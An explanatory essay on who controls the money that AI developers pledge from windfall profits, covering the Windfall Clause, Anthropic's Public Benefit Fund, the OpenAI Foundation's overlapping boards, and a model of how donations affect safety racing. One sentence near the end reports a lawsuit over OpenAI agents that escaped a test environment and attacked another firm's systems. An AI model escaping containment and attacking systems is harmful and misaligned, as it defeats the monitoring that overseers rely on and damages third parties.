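# Who decides where AI windfall money goes: the discretion of the developers who pledge it

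## What a windfall pledge leaves the firm to decide

A windfall pledge is a promise by a firm or its owners to give away part of a windfall, meaning profits or gains in share value far beyond what a firm normally earns. Here, the windfall would come from advanced artificial intelligence. The best-known version, proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), is a commitment that AI firms would sign before any of them stood to make such profits. More recent promises involve shares that already have a price. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. Investors had valued the company at close to $1 trillion earlier that year, which would make the stake worth nearly $50 billion. According to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), AI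 fortunes could produce some of the largest charitable sums since the era of the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie.

Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that the companies had not yet decided how their schemes would work, how transparent they would be or who would choose the recipients.

### Why people want such pledges

Supporters of windfall pledges imagine a world in which AI does much of the work people are now paid to do. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that pledged money could support people who lose their jobs to automation and offset a shift of income from workers to shareholders, who are far fewer. They also thought people would be less likely to push for drastic political change if their living standards held up. Diamant (2026), in *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*,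 reported rising public support in the United States for policies that spread AI's gains beyond technology companies.

In such a world the recipients would be in a weak position. Workers today can strike, and governments need the taxes they pay. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, set out a common argument that democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution partly because employers needed literate workers in cities, and those workers could organise. If machines do the work, people have no labour to withhold. Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, say citizens would then be "passive recipients or clients, not stakeholders" who can only hope that nobody cuts their payments. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that a state that lives on taxes from AI profits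 has little incentive to keep its citizens represented.

Oil states are the usual comparison, but some writers overstate it. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. The Gulf states are the more instructive case because their citizens are not poor. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) groups the Gulf states with financially dependent spouses as examples of a different danger, that people who rely on someone else's money may lose the ability to leave a bad arrangement or to cope when circumstances change.

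Trammell and Ho point out that nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour the market values little, above all the elderly, and that these transfers could in principle continue forever. But pensioners can vote against a government that cuts their pensions, while nobody outside a company can vote against its board. Trammell and Ho also rank schemes by how much control each gives people over the machines and companies that produce the income, and they place philanthropic giving last, below a state basic income.

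### The five decisions

Any pledge settles five decisions or leaves them open.

Most obviously, the firm decides who receives the money. Anthropic has mentioned large donations to established nonprofits and direct payments to "specific populations", which it has not named. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

The firm also decides what form the gift takes. It can pay cash to individuals, make grants to organisations, hand over shares, or give its own products, usually as credits for an AI model. Firms often combine these forms. Fortune (2026) reported that under Anthropic's Claude Corps programme, which places AI-trained fellows in nonprofits, at least 400 host organisations are to get a $10,000 grant along with free credits for Claude. Unlike credits, cash leaves the recipient free to buy something else, including a competitor's product.

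Conditions are whatever the recipient must do, use, publicise or refrain from to get or keep the money. Timing covers both when the giving starts and how fast it proceeds. A firm that promises to give $10 billion "over time" could give almost nothing for a decade without breaking its promise.

The last question is who may overrule the firm's choice. It affects all the others, because a body with that power can correct a bad answer to any of them. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) similarly argue that a decision to spread AI's profits gets its legitimacy from the people it affects, so the question of who governs comes before who gets paid. Here, a giver has discretion when it can choose recipients, form, conditions or timing without a rule or another body preventing it.

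### One pledge, written twice

Suppose an imaginary AI firm pledges $10 billion. Its lawyers could draft the promise in either of these ways.

| Decision | Every choice left to the firm | Every choice fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives | Communities affected by AI, as the firm judges | All 10 million adults resident in one named state |
| Form | Money, services or shares | $1,000 each, in cash |
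| Conditions | Any terms the firm thinks fit | None |
| When | Over time | In full, on 1 July after the firm's first year of profits above $100 billion |
| Who may overrule | Nobody outside the firm | A court, if any adult whom the firm left out brings a claim |

Under the open version, the firm could give $6 billion as credits for its own model, valued at list price. If a dollar of credit costs the firm 30 cents to supply, the credits cost it $1.8 billion and bring in many new users. It could pay the other $4 billion in cash at $100 million a year for 40 years. At a discount rate of 10%, which O'Keefe and colleagues used for internet software firms, those payments are worth a little under $1 billion today. The firm would then have kept a $10 billion promise at a cost of about $2.8 billion. It would also have chosen every recipient, and it could place the grants in the districts of legislators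 drafting a bill on AI.

The fixed version rules all of this out, but it is also inflexible. The $1,000 goes to surgeons and judges as well as to laid-off clerks, and if the job losses turn out to be worst in a neighboring state, nobody can redirect any of the money there. The firm still chooses the state, the sum and the trigger, but it does so before it knows which newspapers, unions or officials will later give it trouble, and it cannot revise those choices once it knows.

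Real pledges can fall anywhere between these two. A firm might fix the timing and leave the choice of recipients open, or publish strict criteria for recipients and distribute the windfall as credits.

### Patronage and its relatives

Patronage means giving people benefits to gain or keep their support, loyalty or silence, or that of those who speak for them. A firm practises it when it pays for a drivers' union's training centre, hoping the union will stop opposing driverless trucks.

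In conditional giving, the recipient gets the money only if it does, uses, publicises or refrains from something. For example, a school might get a grant only if its pupils use the firm's tutoring software. In reputational targeting, the giver chooses recipients or causes to improve its own public standing. A firm might endow a children's hospital after news reports that its chatbot harmed teenagers, though the hospital may well be an excellent use of the money.

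Rule-based distribution means paying everyone who meets published criteria, without the giver choosing case by case. For example, every adult in a county might receive $500 on the same day. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova argues for a similar global dividend from AI wealth.

One gift can fit several of these terms. A condition can usually be read in the grant agreement, and a rule is public by definition. Patronage and reputational targeting depend on the giver's motive, which givers seldom announce, so an outsider has to infer them from the pattern of who gets money and when.

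A patron can also gain influence without striking a bargain. A charity that advises laid-off workers might have a budget of $2 million a year, including $500,000 from an AI firm that decides each spring whether to renew its grant. The director has drafted a report criticising the firm, and guesses that the chance of renewal is 80% if the charity keeps quiet and 60% if it publishes. Publishing therefore has an expected cost of $100,000, perhaps somebody's job. Nobody at the firm has asked for anything, and the firm might renew the grant either way. But the director can't know that, so the decision to publish depends on the director's guess. The same calculation applies to an organisation hoping for its first grant.

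The pressure is greater where other money is scarce. Varela, in *AI Industry Philanthropy and the Future of Nonprofit Independence*, describes AI companies offering grants and free staff worth hundreds of millions of dollars to nonprofits that have lost other funding, partly because USAID, the American aid agency, was dissolved. Journalism is a delicate case because newsrooms report on the companies that fund them. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, counts $25 million in cash that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has given American newsrooms in the last few years, which makes it the leading corporate supporter of the country's journalism. Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, urges caution but does not object to how the money has been used. Tofel also thinks newsrooms should not vet their donors, because a list of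 banned donors would raise doubts about how fairly they cover the people on it. If that is right, recipients cannot easily solve the problem by refusing money, and any remedy has to come from how donors give it.

Rule-based distribution removes the director's dilemma. A critic who meets the criteria gets the same payment as an admirer, and both know it.

### What speaks for discretion

There is a good case for leaving choices open, and Anthropic has made part of it. The company chose a flexible structure for its fund because AI is advancing quickly and might disrupt many workers' livelihoods. If that happens, it said, "bolder approaches may be needed" than the $200 million it had already committed to studying and addressing the problem. Nobody can write a sensible formula in 2026 for job losses whose size, place and date are unknown. A firm free to choose where its money goes can send some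 within weeks to a town where a large employer has just automated its offices.

Developers' expertise is also a reason to leave them some of these decisions. They see what their systems can do before anyone else does, which helps them guess which occupations will disappear first, but it doesn't help them much in judging charities. Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed Anthropic's commitment but told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the company should avoid the "arrogance" of earlier technology barons who mistook professional success for philanthropic wisdom.

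Discretion also makes mistakes easier to correct. Staff who pick recipients can drop a failing programme after a year, whereas under a fixed rule the money keeps going to the wrong people until someone with the authority to change the rule does so. But Seger and colleagues warn that philanthropy can be an inconsistent way to redistribute wealth, and that it may deepen inequality if managed badly.

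The most practical argument for this discretion is that firms are more willing to sign a pledge if they can influence where the money goes. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted developers to feel comfortable with whoever distributes it. They also saw an advantage over tax reform, since a pledge requires persuading only individual firms, not a political majority. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) presents a formal model of firms racing to develop AI, in which a firm's view of the donations depends on the mechanism that allocates them to causes.

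Speed, expertise and the ability to correct mistakes are reasons to give somebody discretion, but they do not favour the firm over an independent board, which with a good staff could act as quickly and change its mind as often. The only argument that favours the firm itself is that it may be more willing to sign a pledge if it keeps the choice. That argument is awkward to rely on, since a firm may insist on choosing because it cares about particular causes or because choosing brings influence, and its insistence looks the same in both cases.

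### Private foundations and public charities

American law already limits the discretion of some donors. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, classes every charitable organisation under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code as either a public charity or a private foundation. According to the IRS's *EO operational requirements*, a public charity generally gets more of its support from the general public or government and interacts more with the public. Churches, schools and hospitals qualify as public charities. A private foundation typically has a family or small group in control and gets much of its money from a few sources and from investments. The IRS presumes that an organisation is a private foundation unless it applies for public charity status and meets the tests.

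Private foundations face tighter rules because the public sees less of what they do. According to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Private Foundation Rules*, a foundation must spend 5% of its assets each year, excluding those it uses directly in its charitable work, or pay an excise tax. Grants and administrative costs both count towards the total. The requirement is meant to stop foundations from hoarding money forever. A foundation with $10 billion of investments would have to spend at least $500 million a year. Separate rules tax self-dealing, meaning transactions between the foundation and insiders such as its major donors and managers.

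The 5% payout rule sets a minimum pace for a private foundation's spending, and the self-dealing rules keep insiders from taking its money for themselves. The trustees remain free to choose among outsiders. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is exempt from the 5% rule because it is a public charity.

Anthropic's fund is instead a limited-liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. Experts who spoke to Pollard and Grantham-Philips said that an LLC has no minimum payout and fewer disclosure requirements, and that it can make payments to individuals that a 501(c)(3) charity could not. Anthropic could therefore send cash straight to laid-off workers, but it could also wait as long as it likes. The critic Gary Marcus accused the company of courting public favour "while still holding control". The arrangement has a tax disadvantage, since Anthropic can claim a deduction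 only once the shares move to a public charity.

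## The Windfall Clause proposal of 2020

In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues expanded their short paper on the Windfall Clause into a full report. An AI firm that signed the clause would enter a binding contract with a distributor, a body that receives the pledged money and passes it on.

Most of the report is about getting firms to make the promise. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe, the lead author, compared the problem to a funnel. The team had worked mainly on the top, where firms commit to pay, and had left for later most of the bottom, where somebody must decide what to do with the money. Still, the report includes a short section on what a good distributor would be like and an appendix that sketches three of them.

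### How much money there would be to allocate

The clause works like an income tax with brackets. The amount a firm owes depends on its yearly profit as a share of gross world product, the combined output of every country. O'Keefe and colleagues applied illustrative rates to a hypothetical firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060. The OECD had forecast world output of $268 trillion for that year. Both sums are in 2010 dollars.

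| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this band | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2.412 trillion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | $0 |
| Total | | $5 trillion | $488.12 billion |

The firm would owe nearly $500 billion, a little under 10% of its profit for that year. Americans gave less than that to charity in 2018, about $428 billion. A private foundation that spent the legal minimum of 5% would need nearly $10 trillion in assets to give away as much in a year. If the average grant were $10 million, the distributor's staff would have to approve almost 200 grants every working day, and do the same the following year.

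*The Windfall Clause* identifies only one existing firm profitable enough to owe anything. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, made about $111 billion in 2018 and would have owed roughly $250 million on that profit. The proposal deliberately sets the rate in the second band low but above zero. Small early payments would give distributors a reason to work out their procedures, and people are more likely to argue about procedures on their merits while little money is at stake.

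### Four aims and where they conflict

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted a distributor to be effective, accountable and legitimate, and they wanted firms to accept it.

An effective distributor does as much good as it can with each dollar. "The Windfall Clause" concedes that people disagree about what counts as good, and it also considers a narrower goal, repairing the harm that AI itself does, such as unemployment. It says the money should probably go worldwide but does not settle how to divide it. An equal split of the $488 billion among the 193 members of the United Nations would give Nauru, with about 12,000 people, around $200,000 per inhabitant, and India less than $2.

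Accountability means stopping the people in charge from spending the money to benefit themselves or a narrow group. The proposed tools include written reasons for important decisions, a rule that at least two people approve every payment, rewards for whistleblowers and a legal duty to act for the benefit of others.

On legitimacy, *The Windfall Clause* argues that if the money is for everyone, everyone should have some voice in how it is spent. For example, people might elect some of the managers or have the right to challenge them in court.

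Firms also have to want to sign. The cost would look modest in advance. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards would face an expected cost of about $650 million in present value. (They reduced each payment by 10% for every year of delay. The usual way of discounting at 10% gives about $1.1 billion.) To make signing more attractive, they proposed celebrating firms that signed and "allowing firms to have some influence over how the windfall is spent". The report disclosed that OpenAI had helped to fund it and employed O'Keefe when it came out.

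These aims could conflict. The charities that do the most good per dollar tend to work in the poorest countries, so a distributor that cared only about effectiveness might spend nothing in Ohio, even if AI had just closed the state's call centres. *The Windfall Clause* suggested that a distributor could set aside a fixed sum for every country, which would make the scheme easier to defend in Ohio but would do less good overall. Electing the managers raises a similar problem, since voters may prefer spending on a new stadium to spending on deworming tablets.

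The conflict between accountability and the firms' consent matters most for developers' discretion. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted accountability partly to limit powerful actors' influence over the money, but they also offered influence to any firm with a windfall, which would be one of the most powerful actors in the world. They did not say how much influence a firm would have, or at what stage. A firm would have far less room for patronage if it helped write the distributor's charter decades before any windfall than if it commented on each year's list of grants.

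### The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund

Specialists in fields such as public health, economics and psychology would manage this fund and choose its recipients, making grants to whatever projects improved human welfare most cheaply. They might earn bonuses based on how many years of healthy life their grants produced per dollar, as estimated by an independent auditor.

O'Keefe and colleagues listed many checks on these managers. Several of them, or a majority, would have to approve each grant. They would come from different countries and could not approve grants that mainly benefited their own countries. Votes could be secret. Caps on the size of a grant, or on what one country could receive, would limit how much a government could take by corrupting one manager.

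These are sensible protections against bribery and against governments that pressure their own citizens, but they do less to restrain the firm. *The Windfall Clause* does not specify who would appoint the managers, and a firm that appointed them could influence their decisions without bribery.

In return the firm would get publicity. The fund might have to supply it with videos, photographs and reports about successful projects. *The Windfall Clause* also suggested that grants could be conditional on the recipient publicising the firm's connection with the project, so that the people the project helped would feel goodwill towards the firm. A clinic might have to hang the firm's name over its door, which costs little and may seem a fair return for the money. But a clinic director who has just thanked the firm on local television would find it hard to criticise the firm a month later. The condition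 would be much harder to defend if the recipient were a newspaper.

### Contract plaintiffs

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the fund's charter to give a third party the right to monitor the managers and sue them, which is the most unusual of the fund's checks. In the United States, usually only a state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money, and attorneys general have little reason to do so. Manne (1999), in *Agency Costs and the Oversight of Charitable Organizations*, proposed that charities or their founders hire such third parties, called contract plaintiffs, to watch the managers independently and sue them if they broke the charity's charter or their legal duties. Contract plaintiffs would have to compete for the work, which Manne expected to discourage frivolous lawsuits.

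Some evidence suggests that a right to sue changes how charities behave. *Valuing the Right to Sue* compares the tax returns of American private foundations between states that differ in whether donors can sue a charity's managers. Where donors could sue, foundations received substantially more in donations and spent a smaller share of their budgets on administration. The effects were smaller and less certain among large charities that run their own programmes.

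That study is about donors, though, and the donor here would be the AI firm. If the firm could sue the managers, it would regain some of the influence that the fund was supposed to take away. An outsider hired by someone other than the firm would avoid this problem.

Someone suing for breach of contract also needs a rule to enforce. A judge can see the problem if a manager sends $50 million to a brother-in-law's company. But if the managers pass over every charity that has criticised the firm, they can claim that other projects did more good, and that claim would be hard to disprove under a charter that requires them to maximise global welfare.

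### The Windfall Trust

The Windfall Trust, which shares its name with a present-day organisation, would remove the choice of recipients by making all living people, or perhaps all adults, beneficiaries with equal claims. Trustees would still have discretion over how much to pay out now and how much to invest for later beneficiaries. Beneficiaries could hold them to the ordinary legal duties of trustees. In case a government tried to seize the money, O'Keefe and colleagues suggested having several trusts in different countries and a way to cut off any that became corrupt.

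Divided equally among 10 billion people, $488 billion would come to about $49 each per year. If the firm's profits reached 10% of world output, it would owe about $4.8 trillion, or roughly $485 each. Even at $49 each, a family of five would receive $245 a year, which would be welcome to a family living on a few dollars a day, though most Americans would hardly notice it.

*The Windfall Clause* questioned whether cash for everyone should be the whole plan. It cited the charity evaluator GiveWell, which had found that malaria prevention and deworming did more good per dollar than cash grants. Equal payments also give no extra help to people who have lost their jobs to AI, and people who receive small sums separately are unlikely to pool them for a public good such as medical research.

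The firm would gain goodwill, or at least less hostility, from everyone on Earth. O'Keefe and colleagues also thought that people who expected to benefit might press their governments not to interfere with signatories. A fixed rule therefore still leaves the firm some political influence. The firm can't use equal payments to reward one helpful union leader, but it can warn every voter that a new tax on AI would shrink their payment. Few people would care about losing part of $49 a year, but more might care if the payment were several thousand dollars.

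"The Windfall Clause" also suggested that the trust might buy the firm or some of its assets, perhaps with the consent of most living beneficiaries. It presented this as an attraction for signatories, because some of the pledged money would flow back to shareholders. The world's population would own something valuable if the trustees paid a fair price, but if they overpaid, the firm would recover part of its gift.

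### The AI for Good Fund

The AI for Good Fund would spend the windfall on AI projects that serve the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, such as ending hunger and extreme poverty. Teams called pods would do the work, each in a field such as health or infrastructure. An Oversight Body would divide the money among the pods and could merge or close them.

O'Keefe and colleagues sketched a board for the Oversight Body made up of governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives. Only this sketch of theirs gives AI firms seats, and it does so because they know what AI can do. The proposed checks were the mix of members, goals that most countries already accept, and a rule that the Oversight Body could pay only the pods. A contract plaintiff could sue if the Oversight Body broke the rules.

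The firm would benefit from visible proof that AI helps people, and its staff would work closely with the fund. It might also gain customers, since pods would need AI systems and the firm would probably sell the best ones. "The Windfall Clause" raised the concern that the public would dislike seeing a charity pay the firm that funds it. It proposed letting the firm supply its systems as gifts and deduct their value from what it owed. It acknowledged that this was economically equivalent to a sale, but suggested that people might accept it more readily.

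As a safeguard, a pod would have to ask for the product first. This would stop the firm from dumping unwanted credits on a health project, but it would not settle their price. A firm that deducted the full list price could meet its obligation cheaply, like the imaginary firm that paid $6 billion of its pledge in credits. Firms would also sit on the board that decides how much money goes to pods that use AI. Of the three designs, this one comes closest to restoring the firm's discretion.

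### The objection that chief executives would choose

In 2023 a critic of the clause argued that, in practice, it would hand a large part of the profits to the firm's chief executive. Most of an ordinary company's profits belong to its shareholders, including pension funds and millions of people with retirement savings. The chief executive might own 10% as a founder, or far less as a hired manager. Under the clause, somebody has to spend a share of the profits for the benefit of humanity, a phrase so vague that whoever runs the company could fit almost any favourite cause under it.

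A fund restricted to public causes may be nearly as good as personal wealth for a chief executive who is already very rich and cares a great deal about politics, as many very rich people do. The chief executive could not buy luxuries with the money, but would already have them. The critic expected boards to stop only the worst abuses, since founders of technology companies often hold extra votes or fill their boards with friends.

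The critic supposed that management might direct about half of the profits. Under the report's rates, the share would always be below half, and in the $5 trillion example it is just under a tenth. Even so, a hired chief executive who owned 1% of that firm would have a claim on about $45 billion of the year's remaining profit. Control of the clause money would add $488 billion, raising the total to almost 12 times that amount.

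The critic's main worry was about safety. Supporters hoped the clause would calm the race to build advanced AI, because the winner would keep less and the losers would share in the gains. But if the winning chief executive chooses the causes, chief executives who disagree about politics have a new reason to race. The losers would have to watch a rival spend hundreds of billions of dollars on causes they may detest, and their own shares in the winning company would be worth less than they would have been without the clause.

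Defenders replied that the chief executive would not be spending the money, because in all three of the report's sketches the firm pays it to an outside body. The critic accepted this but answered that no firm known to have made such a pledge had created a binding trust. Even if a firm meant to create one, its managers would have plenty of say over the trust's design.

That answer still largely holds in late 2026. No major developer appears to have signed the clause or set up any of the three distributors. Pollard and Grantham-Philips write that Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund will sit "within the company". OpenAI is a partial exception because the OpenAI Foundation, which holds shares in the company, is a legally separate charity, though it also controls the company.

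One possible fix is to let shareholders direct the donations in proportion to their holdings. The critic thought this would improve chief executives' incentives but make the clause much less distinctive. A shareholder who already gives $1 million a year to a university could send it $1 million of clause money instead and keep their own $1 million.

The critic preferred to name the beneficiaries in advance. If every firm named the same ones, the losing firms would see the same causes funded whoever won, and lobbyists would have less to gain from courting the winner. The critic admitted that none of the candidate beneficiaries was ideal. Firms could instead agree on a distributor and let it pick the final recipients. This would keep some flexibility, but the firms would have to agree on who appoints the distributor's managers.

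### How the choice of causes affects the race

Bova, Müller and Harack modeled this concern mathematically in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. They built on an older model in which firms race to build a transformative AI system and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A higher level slows a firm down. The winner's safety level is the probability that the world avoids a disaster, which would leave every firm with nothing.

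In the model, how much a firm cuts corners depends on its enmity, *e*, which measures how much it dislikes a rival winning. At 0, a firm is as happy to see a rival win as to win itself, and at 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The clause adds *p*, the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and donation enmity, *d*, which measures how much the firms dislike where that share goes. When *d* is 0, they value the donations as highly as their own profits, and when it is 1, they consider the donations as bad as a disaster.

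Suppose there is no disaster and the whole prize is worth 1. The winner keeps 1 − *p* and gets some satisfaction from the donations, for a total of 1 − *pd*. The loser gets the same amount minus *e*(1 − *p*), because it dislikes the profits that the winner keeps. Dividing that gap by the winner's total gives the enmity that now drives the race:

effective enmity = *e* × (1 − *p*) / (1 − *pd*)

When the firms know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead over the second firm divided by effective enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The second firm can always overtake by being more reckless, so the leader gives up safety until the second firm no longer finds overtaking worth the extra risk. The less the second firm minds losing, the more careful the leader can be.

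Take two firms with enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, and suppose that they pledge half the prize.

| Arrangement | Effective enmity | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | 0.50 | 60% | 0.40 |
| Causes that both firms like (*d* = 0.2) | 0.28 | 28% | 0.65 |
| Causes that both firms dislike (*d* = 0.8) | 0.42 | 52% | 0.29 |
| Winner picks causes it loves (*d* = 0) and its rival dislikes (*d* = 0.8) | 0.65 | 69% | 0.31 |

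When the money goes to causes that both firms like, the clause cuts the risk of disaster by more than half, and the leader gains from signing. If both firms dislike the causes, the risk falls only slightly and the leader does better to refuse. Bova, Müller and Harack also looked at firms that must decide before they know who is ahead. In a typical race between two firms with enmity of 0.5, both gain from pledging the entire prize if donation enmity is at most about 0.4. That limit rises as more firms join the race.

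Their model gives winner and loser the same donation enmity. The last row drops that assumption to represent the critic's case, in which the winner's chief executive chooses the beneficiaries. In that row, the clause makes a disaster more likely than having no clause at all. Naming widely liked beneficiaries in advance would move the firms from the last row to the second. Nobody has measured donation enmity, so the sizes of these effects are only illustrative.

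The size of the pledge also matters. The firm in the $5 trillion example gives away about a tenth of its profit, not half. With a pledge of a tenth, even funding causes that both firms like would lower the chance of disaster only from 60% to about 56%.

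## The OpenAI Foundation: who controls the money and when it is spent

The OpenAI Foundation already nominally does the job that O'Keefe and colleagues gave to their distributors. It holds part of an AI company's gains and is supposed to use them for the public. At the end of 2025, its shares and rights to shares in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion, which made it the largest charity in the United States by assets. But it is not the outside body that O'Keefe and colleagues wanted firms to pay, since nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

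### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a commercial subsidiary whose investors could earn profits only up to a cap. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, so the arrangement worked much like a windfall pledge.

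In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit would run charitable programmes. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise OpenAI as a charity, pressed it to keep the nonprofit in control, and OpenAI changed the plan. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025.

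The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and gave up its claim to profits above the cap. In return it got about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It also got a warrant entitling it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would take growth of nearly 17% a year.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition critical of the change, notes that the nonprofit's stake under the earlier plan was reportedly worth about $30 billion. The coalition still thought it unlikely that the final terms matched what the nonprofit had given up, but it could not check because OpenAI had not disclosed the details of the caps or the size of the warrant. The difference would be greatest in an enormous windfall, because under the old arrangement the nonprofit would have received all further profit once investors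 reached their caps. As a 26% owner, it has a claim on 26% of that profit, plus whatever the warrant adds.

### What the two states required

California's Attorney General set out the state's conditions in the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed the day before the deal closed. Delaware obtained similar commitments, which its Department of Justice lists in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are all of humanity.

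Most of the California terms concern control of the company. Only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. A majority of those directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The company's own board decides who counts as independent. Within a year, at least one Foundation director besides the chair of its safety committee had to serve on the Foundation's board but not the company's.

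The company must have a conflict-of-interest policy, and only independent directors may sit on its audit, pay and nominations committees. Anyone who serves on both boards must attend yearly training on the duties they owe to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training together.

One short clause on charitable assets states that the Foundation holds such assets in California and requires the board to carry out the charitable purpose in its certificate of incorporation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure the assets went to their intended purpose. But that purpose, benefiting humanity, is broad enough to cover a cancer laboratory, a local newspaper or a course in using ChatGPT.

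The memorandum settles very little about the five decisions that any pledge involves.

| Decision | What the California memorandum requires |
|---|---|
| Who receives | Any use that fits the Foundation's charitable purpose |
| Form | No rule, but the company must supply the Foundation with the services it reasonably needs, free of charge |
| Conditions | No rule |
| Timing | No minimum payout and no dates |
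| Who may overrule | The attorney general can go to court but has no power to approve grants |

The free services include OpenAI's models, research and staff. If the company and the Foundation disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. Because the company can't charge the Foundation for these services, it can't do what the imaginary firm did and pay its pledge in credits at list price. It could still gain users if the Foundation built its programmes around OpenAI's products.

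The Foundation must also give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain changes, such as a change of control at the company or a move of either headquarters out of the state. It can make a grant of any size without notice, and the memorandum has no clause on selling the Foundation's ordinary shares. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, but the Foundation has no similar duty to explain its choice of grants. Members of one of the Foundation's board committees must, though, be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year.

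Bonta is willing to take the Foundation to court. In November 2026, California sued the Foundation and the company over an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked another firm's systems. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns safety, where the state could point to specific monitoring failures. A suit over the Foundation's giving would be harder to win, for the same reason that a contract plaintiff would struggle to challenge a distributor's choice of grants.

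### Two boards with nine directors in common

In January 2026, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. In July, two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted in a September update that both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

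Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board, but not the company's, on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline for a second such director. California's wording calls for a "current" director to take that role, which could mean someone already on the Foundation's board in October 2025. Delaware's simply requires two directors who do not serve on the company's board, and even OpenAI's critics accept that Christiano's appointment met the condition.

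Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, and they can decide anything without the other two, Kolter and Christiano. Suppose a charity asks the Foundation for $20 million to campaign for a law making AI developers pay for accidents. The directors ought to consider only whether the grant would serve the mission, but nine of them also help run a company that might lose billions under such a law. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests. On other matters they may consider them, and the coalition Not For Private Gain regretted that the stricter rule did not extend to areas such as lobbying. It doubted that even conscientious people acting in good faith could consistently keep the two roles separate.

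The harshest recent assessment is the *OpenAI Report Card* of October 2026, which concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It has no byline, but it refers to a letter its authors sent Bonta in May 2026. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) announced such a letter that month from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations. The report card is therefore almost certainly the work of that coalition, which has campaigned against the restructuring from the start.

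They also list business deals between OpenAI and companies in which its leaders own shares. For example, about two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, which makes AI chips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Adam D'Angelo, a director, both held equity in Cerebras and sit on the Foundation's board. The deal shows how many interests the directors have to set aside when they meet as the Foundation, though it is a commercial contract rather than a grant and is not evidence that anyone has steered charitable money.

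Some evidence suggests that the Foundation can act independently. In a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought against the company, Kolter testified that the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that nobody had resisted. But that committee's job is to check the company's safety decisions, and its chair is a director who is not on the company's board, whereas nobody comparable is in charge of grants.

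Much of the Foundation's senior staff also comes from the company. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, the Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, named five senior hires, three of whom had worked at OpenAI. One of them, the co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, leads its AI resilience programme, which deals with the dangers of AI. The head of life sciences, Jacob Trefethen, came from Coefficient Giving, an independent grantmaker. The board was looking for an executive director, and the post was still vacant in September.

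### Control without ownership

The Foundation's power over the company's board comes from a special class of shares, Class N, which is separate from the common stock that makes up its 26% stake. The Foundation could therefore sell that whole stake and still appoint the board, as Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. (Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy both lead nonprofits that belong to EyesOnOpenAI.) Under the memorandum, as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock, the company generally needs its written consent to issue more of it or to give other new shares a vote in electing directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock.

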